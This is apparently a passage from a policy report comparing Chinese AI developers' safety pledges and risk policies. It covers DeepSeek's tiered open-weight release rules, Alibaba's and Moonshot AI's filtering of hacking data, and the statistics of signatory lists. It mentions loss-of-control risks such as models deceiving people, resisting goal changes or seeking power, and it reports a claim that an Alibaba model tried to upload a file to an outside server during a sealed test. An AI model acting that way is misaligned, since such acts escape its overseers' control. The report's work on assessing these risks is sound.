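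American trade restrictions are the least convincing of the common explanations. They could plausibly put a company off Western initiatives, or make it doubt that good behaviour would earn it anything, but they don't forbid it to sign a safety pledge. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Zhipu AI stayed on the Seoul list, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list about three weeks later. The restrictions might have more influence on the pledge organised in Washington, but Chinese companies had no chance to sign it.

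The Paris Call could still provide better evidence than any of this, because it remains open for endorsement. If France publicly invited a named Chinese developer to endorse it, the reply would help show whether the company was missing because nobody had asked it or because it did not want to sign.

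## DeepSeek: a domestic signatory with its own risk policy

DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024 and has never signed the Seoul commitments. On 3 December 2026 it nevertheless published a risk policy that resembles the safety frameworks Seoul signatories promised. The policy includes conditions under which DeepSeek will not publish a model's weights. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list has published anything similar.

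### Two years between the pledge and the policy

DeepSeek's absence from the original Seoul list in May 2024 probably means very little. The company was about a year old, and Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek* that people in China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. The summit's organisers approached other Chinese developers besides Zhipu AI, but there is no particular reason to think DeepSeek was one of them.

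DeepSeek was still fairly obscure when it became one of the first 17 signatories of the AIIA commitments on 24 December 2024. It announced its V3 model two days later, and the reasoning model R1 followed in January. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the two models on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 18%, cutting its market value by $589 billion. DeepSeek had signed the domestic pledge almost five weeks before it drew worldwide attention, so that attention can't have pushed it to sign.

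The British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the Seoul list 11 days after the fall in Nvidia's shares. DeepSeek was by then the most famous AI developer in China, so obscurity cannot explain why it was still absent. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked DeepSeek to join.

Outsiders learned little about DeepSeek's safety work over the next two years. AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3* lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown", although DeepSeek had signed the AIIA commitments before it announced the model. The Future of Life Institute found no safety framework in 2025 either. DeepSeek disclosed more about how it built its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes its description of V3's training data, in which DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

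Observers disagree about whether DeepSeek backed the revised domestic commitments of July 2025. The company was expected to brief the UN Security Council in September 2026, but apparently did not.

### What the policy covers

The public document is a 12-page summary of an internal framework. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) relays the company's statement of purpose, which is to identify, measure and reduce "systemic risks" throughout a model's life. DeepSeek concentrates on four of them:

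- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological harm
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

The last category goes well beyond anything in the domestic pledge. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), it includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, resist changes to their goals, seek power, or build other AI systems on their own.

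For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive its users but shows no inclination to and one that can and does.

The third answer depends on how people will get the model. DeepSeek offers models as open weights and as a hosted service, available through its website and an API. The hosted service's filters don't come with the weights, so DeepSeek assesses the two channels separately, and approval for one does not cover the other, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before an open-weight release, evaluators switch off the service-level safeguards and test the model again in all four areas.

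This test is sensible but may be too easy. ChinaTechNews describes it as removing only the external filters, so a model could pass mainly because of refusals that a skilled attacker would remove within a week by further training.

The evaluators then combine the test results with a model of how harm might occur. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, they record the harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The marginal contribution is what one more model adds to the dangers people already face. The cumulative contribution presumably covers the combined effect of many releases, each of which may look harmless.

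### Three tiers for open weights

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. It makes this comparison separately for each of the four risks and ignores overall rankings.

- **L1** is for a model below the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can offer it as a service and publish the weights once it passes the usual safety assessment.
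- **L2** is for a model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but remains below the frontier. DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, which examines how close the model comes to a level of risk the company will not accept. It also has to put safeguards in place, preferably ones that still work after release, complete the test without filters, and consider releasing the model in stages. An internal ethics committee must approve.
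- **L3** is for a model at or above the frontier. DeepSeek cannot publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has documented that margin internally. The committee must approve here too.

Accounts of the policy differ on whether DeepSeek compares models by risk or by capability. 程 describes L1 models as having lower risk than the strongest open-weight model, while Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and most other reports describe them as having lower capabilities. A highly capable model with good safeguards might therefore be L1 on the first reading and L2 on the second.

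The ethics committee oversees the whole policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will have spent months building the model and will want it released. DeepSeek tries to limit this conflict of interest by keeping the teams that evaluate models independent of the teams that release them, but everyone still works for the same management.

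Chinese rules from April 2026 require companies to set up AI ethics committees, so DeepSeek may have needed one anyway, and the committee's existence is weak evidence of unusual caution. Its power to block a release of open weights is stronger evidence, if the committee uses it.

### One model, two decisions

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and wants to offer it through both channels. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean more dangerous ability. A real comparison would be less precise because, according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has no fixed numerical limits.

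| Risk | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 70 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 40 | 50 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 60 | 70 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 65 | L1 |

The new model averages 50, below the open-weight average of 52.5. An overall ranking would have put it in L1 and would not have reflected its strong hacking ability.

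DeepSeek first considers the hosted service, and can reasonably approve the model for its website if the service's filters block nearly all requests for attack code. To assess a release of the weights, the evaluators turn off those filters and carry out red-line analyses for cyberattack and manipulation. Before the committee decides, DeepSeek might train the model to refuse more requests, since that training comes with the weights, and give a few security companies early access. If the committee refuses to release the weights, customers can still use the hosted version.

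A score of 80 on cyberattack would have put the model at L3 in that area, and a single L3 result is enough to trigger the strictest rule for the whole model. DeepSeek would then need a documented safety margin before publishing the weights. If it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, it could pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

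### Tiers that move with the competition

If a rival published the weights of a model that scores 75 on cyberattack and 65 on manipulation a week before the decision, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 in all four areas. DeepSeek would no longer need the red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although its model would be as dangerous as before.

Something like this could have happened in 2026 if the policy had already existed. DeepSeek released V4 with open weights in April, and CFR judged that it trailed American competitors on benchmarks. If V4 matched the strongest open-weight model of the time in any of the four risk areas, it would have been L2 in that area. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* recounts that on 27 July Moonshot AI uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3, which had beaten every rival on a leaderboard for front-end coding.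 After that, an unchanged V4 would have been more likely to count as L1.

A moving standard is defensible. If attackers can already download a more dangerous model, DeepSeek prevents little harm by withholding a weaker one, and it gives up the benefits of openness, such as letting researchers inspect the model and letting defenders run it on their own computers. Relative tiers are also easier to apply than absolute ones. Evaluators can usually tell which of two models is better at hacking, but find it much harder to say at what score a serious attack on a power grid becomes likely.

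The problem with this method is that the boundary between L1 and L2 can only loosen, because nobody can recall published weights. The least cautious developer in the world therefore sets the standard for everyone who uses it. A second dangerous model can also do harm that the first didn't, for example because it is cheaper to run.

DeepSeek has two partial protections against this. It records cumulative risk, and says it will not release anything whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. But an L1 model doesn't require a red-line analysis, the step most likely to reveal that the whole field has gone too far.

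The boundary of L3 also moves. A model that scores 80 is in L3 when the frontier is 80, but it moves to L2 once a foreign company offers a model that scores 90. Chinese models have usually trailed the frontier by about seven months, so DeepSeek will probably deal with L2 much more often than L3. For now, the committee's judgement therefore matters more than the strict rule for L3.

### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

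| Subject | What Seoul signatories promise | What DeepSeek's policy provides | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | Red lines, plus three relative tiers | How wide the safety margin must be |
| Withholding | No development or deployment above the thresholds | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | How DeepSeek decides what is acceptable |
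| Governance | People and money for the task | An ethics committee and independent evaluators | Budgets and the committee's deliberations |
| Transparency | A public framework and openness about models | A public summary and a model card for each general-purpose release | The full red-line analyses |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection against theft and unauthorised release | Whether the defences work |

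DeepSeek comes close to the Seoul text on thresholds. Its policy refers to categories of red lines from the second version of a risk-management framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. These categories are not yet thresholds, because two careful evaluators could agree that a model must not greatly help a novice make a biological weapon and still disagree about whether a particular test result shows that it would. 程 lists measuring the safety margin among the policy's unsolved problems.

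DeepSeek's policy falls short of the Seoul commitments most clearly on development. The Seoul promise to halt covers development as well as release, whereas DeepSeek's tiers apply when it decides whether to release a model. A company following such a policy can therefore finish training a model it considers too dangerous to publish and keep it on its own servers, where thieves might steal it or the model itself might cause damage. By comparison, 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January.

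DeepSeek promises to use each model card to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risks it covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators), and give its reasons for the release. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for a specific model, so DeepSeek would stand out if it kept this promise. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, and Concordia AI published the results in November 2026.

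However, DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most dangerous models. The Seoul text also allows some secrecy of this kind, but without the full analysis, outsiders have to trust DeepSeek on the most important decision.

DeepSeek's promise, reported by 程, that its licences and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in the policy also looks hard to carry out. The company releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, a very short text that permits almost any use. It would have to add separate terms or change the licence, and neither would stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model.

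### What the missing signature meant

DeepSeek's reasons for publishing the policy are unclear. The AIIA commitments could have contributed. In them, DeepSeek promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take "appropriate" measures for open-source releases, and the policy partly specifies what these terms mean. But the policy came almost two years after the commitments, which suggests that something more recent also mattered.

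Government pressure is a plausible reason for DeepSeek's risk policy. After Kimi K3 came out, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, saw signs that the authorities were moving towards tiered rules for open-weight models. DeepSeek may have wanted to show that it could manage the risks itself before a ministry intervened.

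European rules may also have influenced the policy. The four risks closely match those in the EU's code of practice, which also uses the term "systemic risk" but groups radiological and nuclear harm with chemical and biological harm. DeepSeek was not among the code's first signatories either.

DeepSeek now meets a good part of the Seoul pledge, which it never signed. Z.ai signed the pledge in 2024 but said in 2026 that it still had no official published framework. Anyone who used the list of Seoul signatories to judge which Chinese developers have public rules for withholding a model would therefore misjudge both companies. DeepSeek's policy does not make it a Seoul signatory, because the company has made no promise to the British and South Korean governments and can change its policy at any time.

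A useful record would therefore list separately, with dates, what a company signed, what it published and what it did. DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments of December 2024 and published the policy of December 2026, but the record of what it did is nearly empty so far. 刘 doubts that AI companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. For DeepSeek, that conflict will be sharpest when it has an expensive new model and a rival has just published the weights of a similar one. The model card for its next major open-weight release will be the first chance to check whether it has kept its promises.

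## Alibaba and Moonshot AI: one on the domestic list, one on neither

Alibaba was one of the first 17 companies to sign the AIIA commitments in December 2024, but it has not signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not known to have signed either; it is absent from the Seoul list and from the AIIA's first 17 signatories. In autumn 2026, both companies removed training data that would have made their new flagship models better at hacking. Moonshot AI published a figure for how much difference this made.

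### How current the lists are

Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot AI is among the 20 signatories on the Seoul list. As of 12 June 2026, the British government had added no names to its page since February 2025. The Future of Life Institute also marked Alibaba Cloud as "Not Signed" in November 2025.

Moonshot AI's status on the domestic list is harder to establish. The China AI Industry Alliance's list of the first 17 signatories includes Alibaba but not Moonshot AI, and a copy from April 2026 had no newer names. But CAICT had already put the total at 22 that January without naming the five newcomers. Moonshot AI could be one of them, since it had become one of China's best-known developers by then and CAICT had good reason to approach it.

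### Which Alibaba signed?

The AIIA list includes Alibaba as Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd., a name few people outside China would connect with a particular AI model. Other sources use different names for the developer, and Alibaba has also invested in several of its competitors, so anyone counting developers has to decide which names to count as one developer.

| Name | Where it appears | How to count it |
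|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. | AIIA list | Alibaba |
| Alibaba Cloud | Future of Life Institute's safety index | Alibaba |
| Qwen team | Announcements of new models | Alibaba |
| Ant Group | AIIA list, under its own name | Separate developer |
| Zhipu AI and MiniMax | AIIA and Seoul lists | Separate developers |
| Moonshot AI | Neither the Seoul list nor the AIIA's first 17 | Separate developer |

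A sensible rule is to treat units as one developer if the same management decides what they train and release. By that rule, Alibaba's cloud business and the Qwen team count as the same developer as the company that signed.

The text doesn't make clear whether a subsidiary's signature binds only the subsidiary, because Commitment I calls for safety teams "within the enterprise" without saying which legal entities the enterprise includes. But the pledge is voluntary anyway, and Alibaba's reputation and its relations with the ministry would suffer if the Qwen team ignored it and Alibaba then argued that only the subsidiary had signed. CAICT also doesn't seem to make this distinction, since it tested Qwen models as Alibaba's.

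It is less clear whether to count Ant separately from Alibaba. Ant grew out of Alibaba's payments business, and the two still have close ties. But Ant trains its own large models and signed separately, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had understood Alibaba's signature to cover it. Merging the two reduces the first AIIA list from 17 developers to 16, so an analyst who does this should say so.

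Investment is a poor reason to count two companies as one developer. The Hindu listed both Alibaba and Tencent among Zhipu AI's backers at the time of the Seoul summit. Both have also backed MiniMax, and Alibaba has backed Moonshot AI. Treating companies linked by investment as one developer would combine Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, reducing SemiAnalysis's nine leading Chinese developers to five at most.

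Under the same logic, companies would also count as signatories to commitments they never made. Alibaba would be on the Seoul list through Zhipu AI and MiniMax, although it has not promised the British and South Korean governments anything. Moonshot AI would be on the domestic list through Alibaba, one of its investors, although Moonshot AI's managers made no promise when Alibaba signed.

Alibaba and Moonshot AI also behave like competitors. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026, it advertised coding scores above those of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The case for treating the two companies as one developer would be stronger if Alibaba gained the power to decide which models Moonshot AI releases, but there is no public sign that it has.

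### Alibaba's safety publications

Alibaba has published safety tools and described some of its precautions, but it is not known to have published a safety framework. METR's list of the twelve companies with such policies in December 2025 included no Chinese developers. That month, the Future of Life Institute placed Alibaba Cloud in the lower of two groups, along with xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and found major gaps across that group in risk-assessment disclosure and whistleblower protection. In its July 2026 edition, the institute credited five American developers with publishing and updating fuller frameworks, but had reservations about these too, because some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

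Qwen (2025) introduced Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as the first safety guardrail model in the Qwen family. A guardrail model reads a user's prompt and another model's answer, and labels each by type and level of risk. A company running a chatbot could use those labels to block dangerous replies. This helps anyone who builds on Qwen, including small firms that couldn't train such a filter themselves. But a guardrail's accuracy doesn't measure the safety of the model behind it, and the public can't learn from Qwen3Guard what would make Alibaba withhold a model.

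According to ChinAI, only four of the 15 models in CAICT's anonymised tests from July 2025 did better than a medium-risk rating. Nine of the 15 were Alibaba's Qwen models, so at least five of those must have been rated medium or high risk. The results don't show which ones, or whether Qwen models did worse than DeepSeek's or Zhipu AI's.

Alibaba said more about specific precautions for Qwen4-Max. According to Stan, the company kept training data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AIIA commitments hardly mention these severe risks, so Alibaba went beyond what its domestic pledge specifically required.

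Alibaba also kept the weights closed, though safety may not have been the main reason. A closed model brings in revenue that an open one might lose to other hosting companies, and Alibaba was selling access to Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads).

In October, three weeks before the launch, Cohere, a Seoul signatory, said that a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. This is one company's account of a competitor's model. Testing before release should catch this kind of behaviour, and Alibaba promised such testing in Commitment II. A published test report for the model would let outsiders see whether Alibaba had looked for this behaviour and missed it.

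### Why Moonshot AI counts as a frontier developer

Moonshot AI's absence from the lists matters because, in independent tests in 2026, its models performed close to the best in the world in several areas.

The company launched Kimi K3 in July. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave it 57 on the Intelligence Index, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The index has since moved to harder tests, so this score can't be compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro's current 47. Artificial Analysis also tested K3 on office tasks that required reading large collections of files and producing spreadsheets or presentations. K3's rating of 1543 was the second highest recorded, behind Claude Fable 5's 1574. The tasks and files were private, so K3 could not have seen the answers in training.

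Its results were weaker elsewhere. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes the model as close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks but far behind in mathematics and cyber capabilities. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI gives the details on cyber:

- In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average. The best American models averaged 28.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 averaged 11. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.
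- On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained the ability to run any code it liked on the target. The leading models did so on about 20.

K3 was still ahead of every other open-weight model the institutes had measured, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with extensive further training, followed in October and closed much of the gap. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at launch. In Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max trails the Kimi model by almost 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

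UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks with stronger defences than those it had used before. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the model the first open-weight one to reach that level. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so Moonshot AI was about four months behind in one of the areas where K3 had been weakest. Neither model got through the hardest network, and Anthropic has stronger models than Mythos 5. But if "frontier developer" includes companies that trail by several months, Moonshot AI clearly qualifies, and it has a better claim than most signatories of the AIIA commitments.

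### What Moonshot AI has disclosed about safety

Moonshot AI has no known public safety framework and was not among the eight companies the Future of Life Institute graded in 2025. However, Moonshot has published one model-specific safety result that is more informative than anything known about Qwen4-Max.

Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept the general coding material. It then compared the model with a similar version trained without these removals. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the other version scored 90.5%, so the released model failed twice as often.

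This reduction is real but modest. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the same test, so Moonshot AI slowed the growth of its model's hacking ability but did not reverse it. This is unsurprising, because understanding how software works helps a person break it. The test is also the company's own, so UK AISI's results are a useful check. They show that the model retained a great deal of hacking ability after the filtering.

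Filtering the training data suits an open-weight model better than external filters or refusal training do. Teaching the model knowledge it never had is harder than removing those safeguards, because the user needs suitable data and enough computing power to train on it. A determined group could still do this training with the weights, which Moonshot AI published in November.

Moonshot AI also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like DeepSeek's tiers, this limit is relative, so it loosens whenever a competitor's model improves. On UK AISI's evidence, K3.1 Pro was within the limit, since it matched a model from June and did not pass the leaders. The limit is an aim rather than a promise, and it covers only cyberattacks. Moonshot AI has not publicly explained who judges where the frontier is or what happens if a model passes it.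 Under DeepSeek's policy, a model with K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would probably need a red-line analysis and ethics committee approval before anyone could download it.

Moonshot AI announced all this on 24 October, 11 days before its deadline for releasing the weights, which gave outsiders time to object. The announcement came too late for SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results, which ended in mid-September. If it had been included, it would probably have been one of the few results available at launch.

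### Similar precautions, different signatures

Moonshot AI announced its filtering 23 days before Alibaba announced something similar. If the AIIA pledge were the main reason that Chinese companies limit dangerous abilities, Alibaba should have been clearly ahead of Moonshot AI.

A shared cause outside the pledge is more likely. AsiaOne reports that in the week before the Kimi launch, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. A company about to publish its model weights online had reason to take notice. Both companies may also have been reacting to growing public fear of AI-powered hacking, or to their own test results. The pledge may still have influenced Alibaba in less visible ways, such as in how it organises its safety teams.

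Moonshot AI has given no known public reason for staying off both lists. Its absence is poor evidence that it doesn't care about safety. Its chief executive had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI before the AIIA pledge existed, and the company later accepted some loss of performance to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers.

### StepFun

StepFun is the other company among SemiAnalysis's nine that is missing from both the Seoul list and the AIIA's first 17. Like Moonshot AI, it was not on the Seoul list as of 12 June 2026, but it could be one of the five unnamed companies that had joined the AIIA pledge by January 2026. METR did not list it among the companies with published safety policies in December 2025. China Economic Review gives SemiAnalysis's results only for the nine developers together, so it is unclear whether any of the 31 published safety results were StepFun's. There is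 no known public explanation for StepFun's absence either, and with so little evidence it would be unfair to call the company careless or careful.

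## What the gaps do to a count of frontier developers

Counting China's frontier developers from the Seoul list would have given one company in May 2024 and three from February 2025. The AIIA's first list would have given 17. The SemiAnalysis study that China Economic Review summarises names nine leading developers. The right number depends on how near the frontier a company has to be, but SemiAnalysis at least chose its nine independently of any pledge.

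### Who is on which list

| Company | Among the nine | Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul, since February 2025 | AIIA's first 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Baidu | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | Yes | No | No | Through Volcano Engine |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tencent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
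| Moonshot AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| StepFun | Yes | No | No | No |
| 01.AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ant Group, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime | No | No | No | Yes |
| China Mobile, China Telecom, 360, Megvii, 4Paradigm | No | No | No | Yes |

No Chinese companies were among the first signatories of the EU code, the White House accord or the Paris Call, so including those rosters would add three columns with "No" for every Chinese developer.

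Coverage is the share of the nine developers that a roster includes, and precision is the share of the roster's names that are among the nine. Since all nine are Chinese, the precision figures for the Seoul roster count only its Chinese signatories.

| Roster | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Seoul, since February 2025 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
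| AIIA's first 17 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| AIIA's first 17, if Volcano Engine does not count as ByteDance | 6 of 9 (67%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |

The Seoul roster omits most of the leading developers, while the AIIA list includes most of them along with ten other companies. Seoul's perfect precision in 2024 means little because it is based on a single company. Precision fell when two more Chinese companies joined, because one of them, 01.AI, has reportedly stopped training its largest models.

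The AIIA figures are probably out of date. CAICT has not named the five companies that had joined by January 2026, so the current figures can only be given as a range. If neither Moonshot AI nor StepFun is among the five, coverage stays at 78% and precision drops to 32% (7 of 22). If both are, coverage rises to 100% and precision stays at 41% (9 of 22). The domestic roster might therefore now include every leading Chinese developer, but most of the companies on it would still be others.

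### Merging the lists

Combining the two rosters to fill the gaps requires counting companies on both lists only once. In December 2024 the Seoul list had 16 names and the AIIA list had 17, with only Zhipu AI on both, so the merged list had 16 + 17 − 1 = 32 companies. Four more companies joined the Seoul list in February 2025, but MiniMax and 01.AI were already on the AIIA list, so the total rose by only two, to 20 + 17 − 3 = 34.

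Merging the lists adds no Chinese companies to the 17 on the AIIA list, because all three Chinese companies on the Seoul list had also signed the AIIA commitments. The merged list still lacks Moonshot AI and StepFun, and it still includes companies such as Megvii and 4Paradigm, which do not train frontier models.

Even removing the duplicates takes some care, because the English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's list uses translated legal names. A program that looks for identical names would find no overlap and report 37 companies, counting three Chinese companies twice.

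### Estimating how many developers both lists miss

Ecologists have a method for estimating the size of a population that they can't count directly. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and check how many have marks. If they marked 50 fish, and 10 of the 40 in the second batch have marks, then the first catch was probably about a quarter of the lake's fish, which makes 200 in all. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two catches and divides by the overlap:

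estimated population = (first list × second list) ÷ names on both lists

Researchers also use the method on people, with two incomplete registers in place of two catches. It is tempting to apply it to AI companies, since there are two rosters with a known overlap. The Seoul list has three Chinese names, the AIIA list has 17, and three companies are on both:

3 × 17 ÷ 3 = 17

The estimate equals the length of the AIIA list, which implies that no Chinese developer is missing from it, but Moonshot AI and StepFun both were. The estimate is also too low when the calculation is restricted to the nine leading developers. Two of them are on the Seoul list and seven, including those two, are on the AIIA list, so the estimate is 2 × 7 ÷ 2 = 7.

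If every company on the shorter list is also on the longer one, the formula returns the length of the longer list. With CAICT's later total of 22 signatories, it would return 22, and China would seem to have gained five developers because five more companies had signed.

The method's main fault is that it assumes independence, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a company any more or less likely to be on the other. The signings aren't independent, because some companies are more willing than others to make public promises and the two texts contain many of the same commitments. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones.

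Suppose a country has 40 developers. Twenty are open to pledges and toss a coin before signing each one, and the other 20 never sign any. Each of two pledges will attract about ten companies, with about five signing both, so the formula gives 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20. This correctly estimates the number of companies open to pledges. The 20 that never sign, which the analyst wanted to find, have no effect on the result.

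The lists also draw on different populations. The Seoul commitments are about frontier models, and foreign governments approached the companies. The AIIA commitments cover AI in general, and a Chinese ministry's institute organised them, so telecoms operators and a security-software company could sign. A company that could join only one list can't appear on both. Using the complete lists makes this problem much worse. The formula would have given 16 × 17 ÷ 1 = 272 developers in December 2024 and 20 × 17 ÷ 3, or about 113, in February 2025. The estimate would have fallen by more than half in about six weeks because two Chinese companies signed a second pledge.

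Three names are also too few for a reliable estimate. If China had 34 developers, twice the estimate, and signing was independent, the chance that three companies picked at random would all be among the AIIA's 17 would be 17/34 × 16/33 × 15/32, or about 11%. An overlap of three out of three is therefore compatible with a much larger population even if every assumption holds.

### How much depends on the reference list

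SemiAnalysis's nine are one firm's choice, so it is worth repeating the calculation with other lists.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers hiring at six notable Chinese AI companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Artificial Analysis's chart of selected models from December 2026 includes eight Chinese developers, all of SemiAnalysis's nine except ByteDance.

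Selecting developers by training compute gives a rather different set. Epoch AI looked for every model trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and had found 33 by mid-2025. Four are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The list includes no models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba.

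A list based on measured capability adds those three back. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In data up to May 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 152, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 both scored 150, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146, compared with 159 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The count of four Chinese developers is a minimum because the index does not score every model.

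| Reference list | Chinese developers | Seoul coverage (since February 2025) | AIIA coverage (first 17) | AIIA precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's nine | 9 | 2 (22%) | 7 (78%) | 41% |
| December 2026 benchmark chart | 8 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) | 35% |
| Six companies in the hiring study | 6 | 2 (33%) | 5 (83%) | 29% |
| Training compute of 10^25 FLOP or more, mid-2025 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 3 (100%) | 18% |
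| Capabilities Index score of 146 or more, spring 2026 | at least 4 | 1 of these 4 (25%) | 3 of these 4 (75%) | at least 18% |

The Seoul roster includes about a fifth to a third of the Chinese developers on each reference list, so the finding that it misses most of them does not depend on SemiAnalysis's judgement. The AIIA roster's precision is below half against every list. Its coverage varies more, and is complete against the compute list only because that list also omits Moonshot AI. Z.ai is the only company on all five reference lists.

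### Why training compute is a poor guide to Chinese developers

Compute is attractive as a criterion because it is a single number that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tests. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But developers often keep their compute figures secret, so others have to estimate them.

Epoch AI estimates training compute in several ways. If a developer discloses the size of the model and of its training data, Epoch AI can calculate the compute fairly directly. It can also use information about which chips the developer used and for how long. Without those details, it takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, and uses the curve to estimate the compute that would explain the undisclosed model's scores. So for some companies, a list based on compute is indirectly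 a list based on capability.

To check this last method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute. It was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move a company across the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Besides the 33 models it counted, Epoch AI identified 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. A count of large models could therefore range from 33 to 55.

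The search may also have favoured Western companies. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven developers known to have enough hardware, of which only ByteDance was Chinese. However, it also checked two China-focused leaderboards for others, which is more than most compilers of such lists do.

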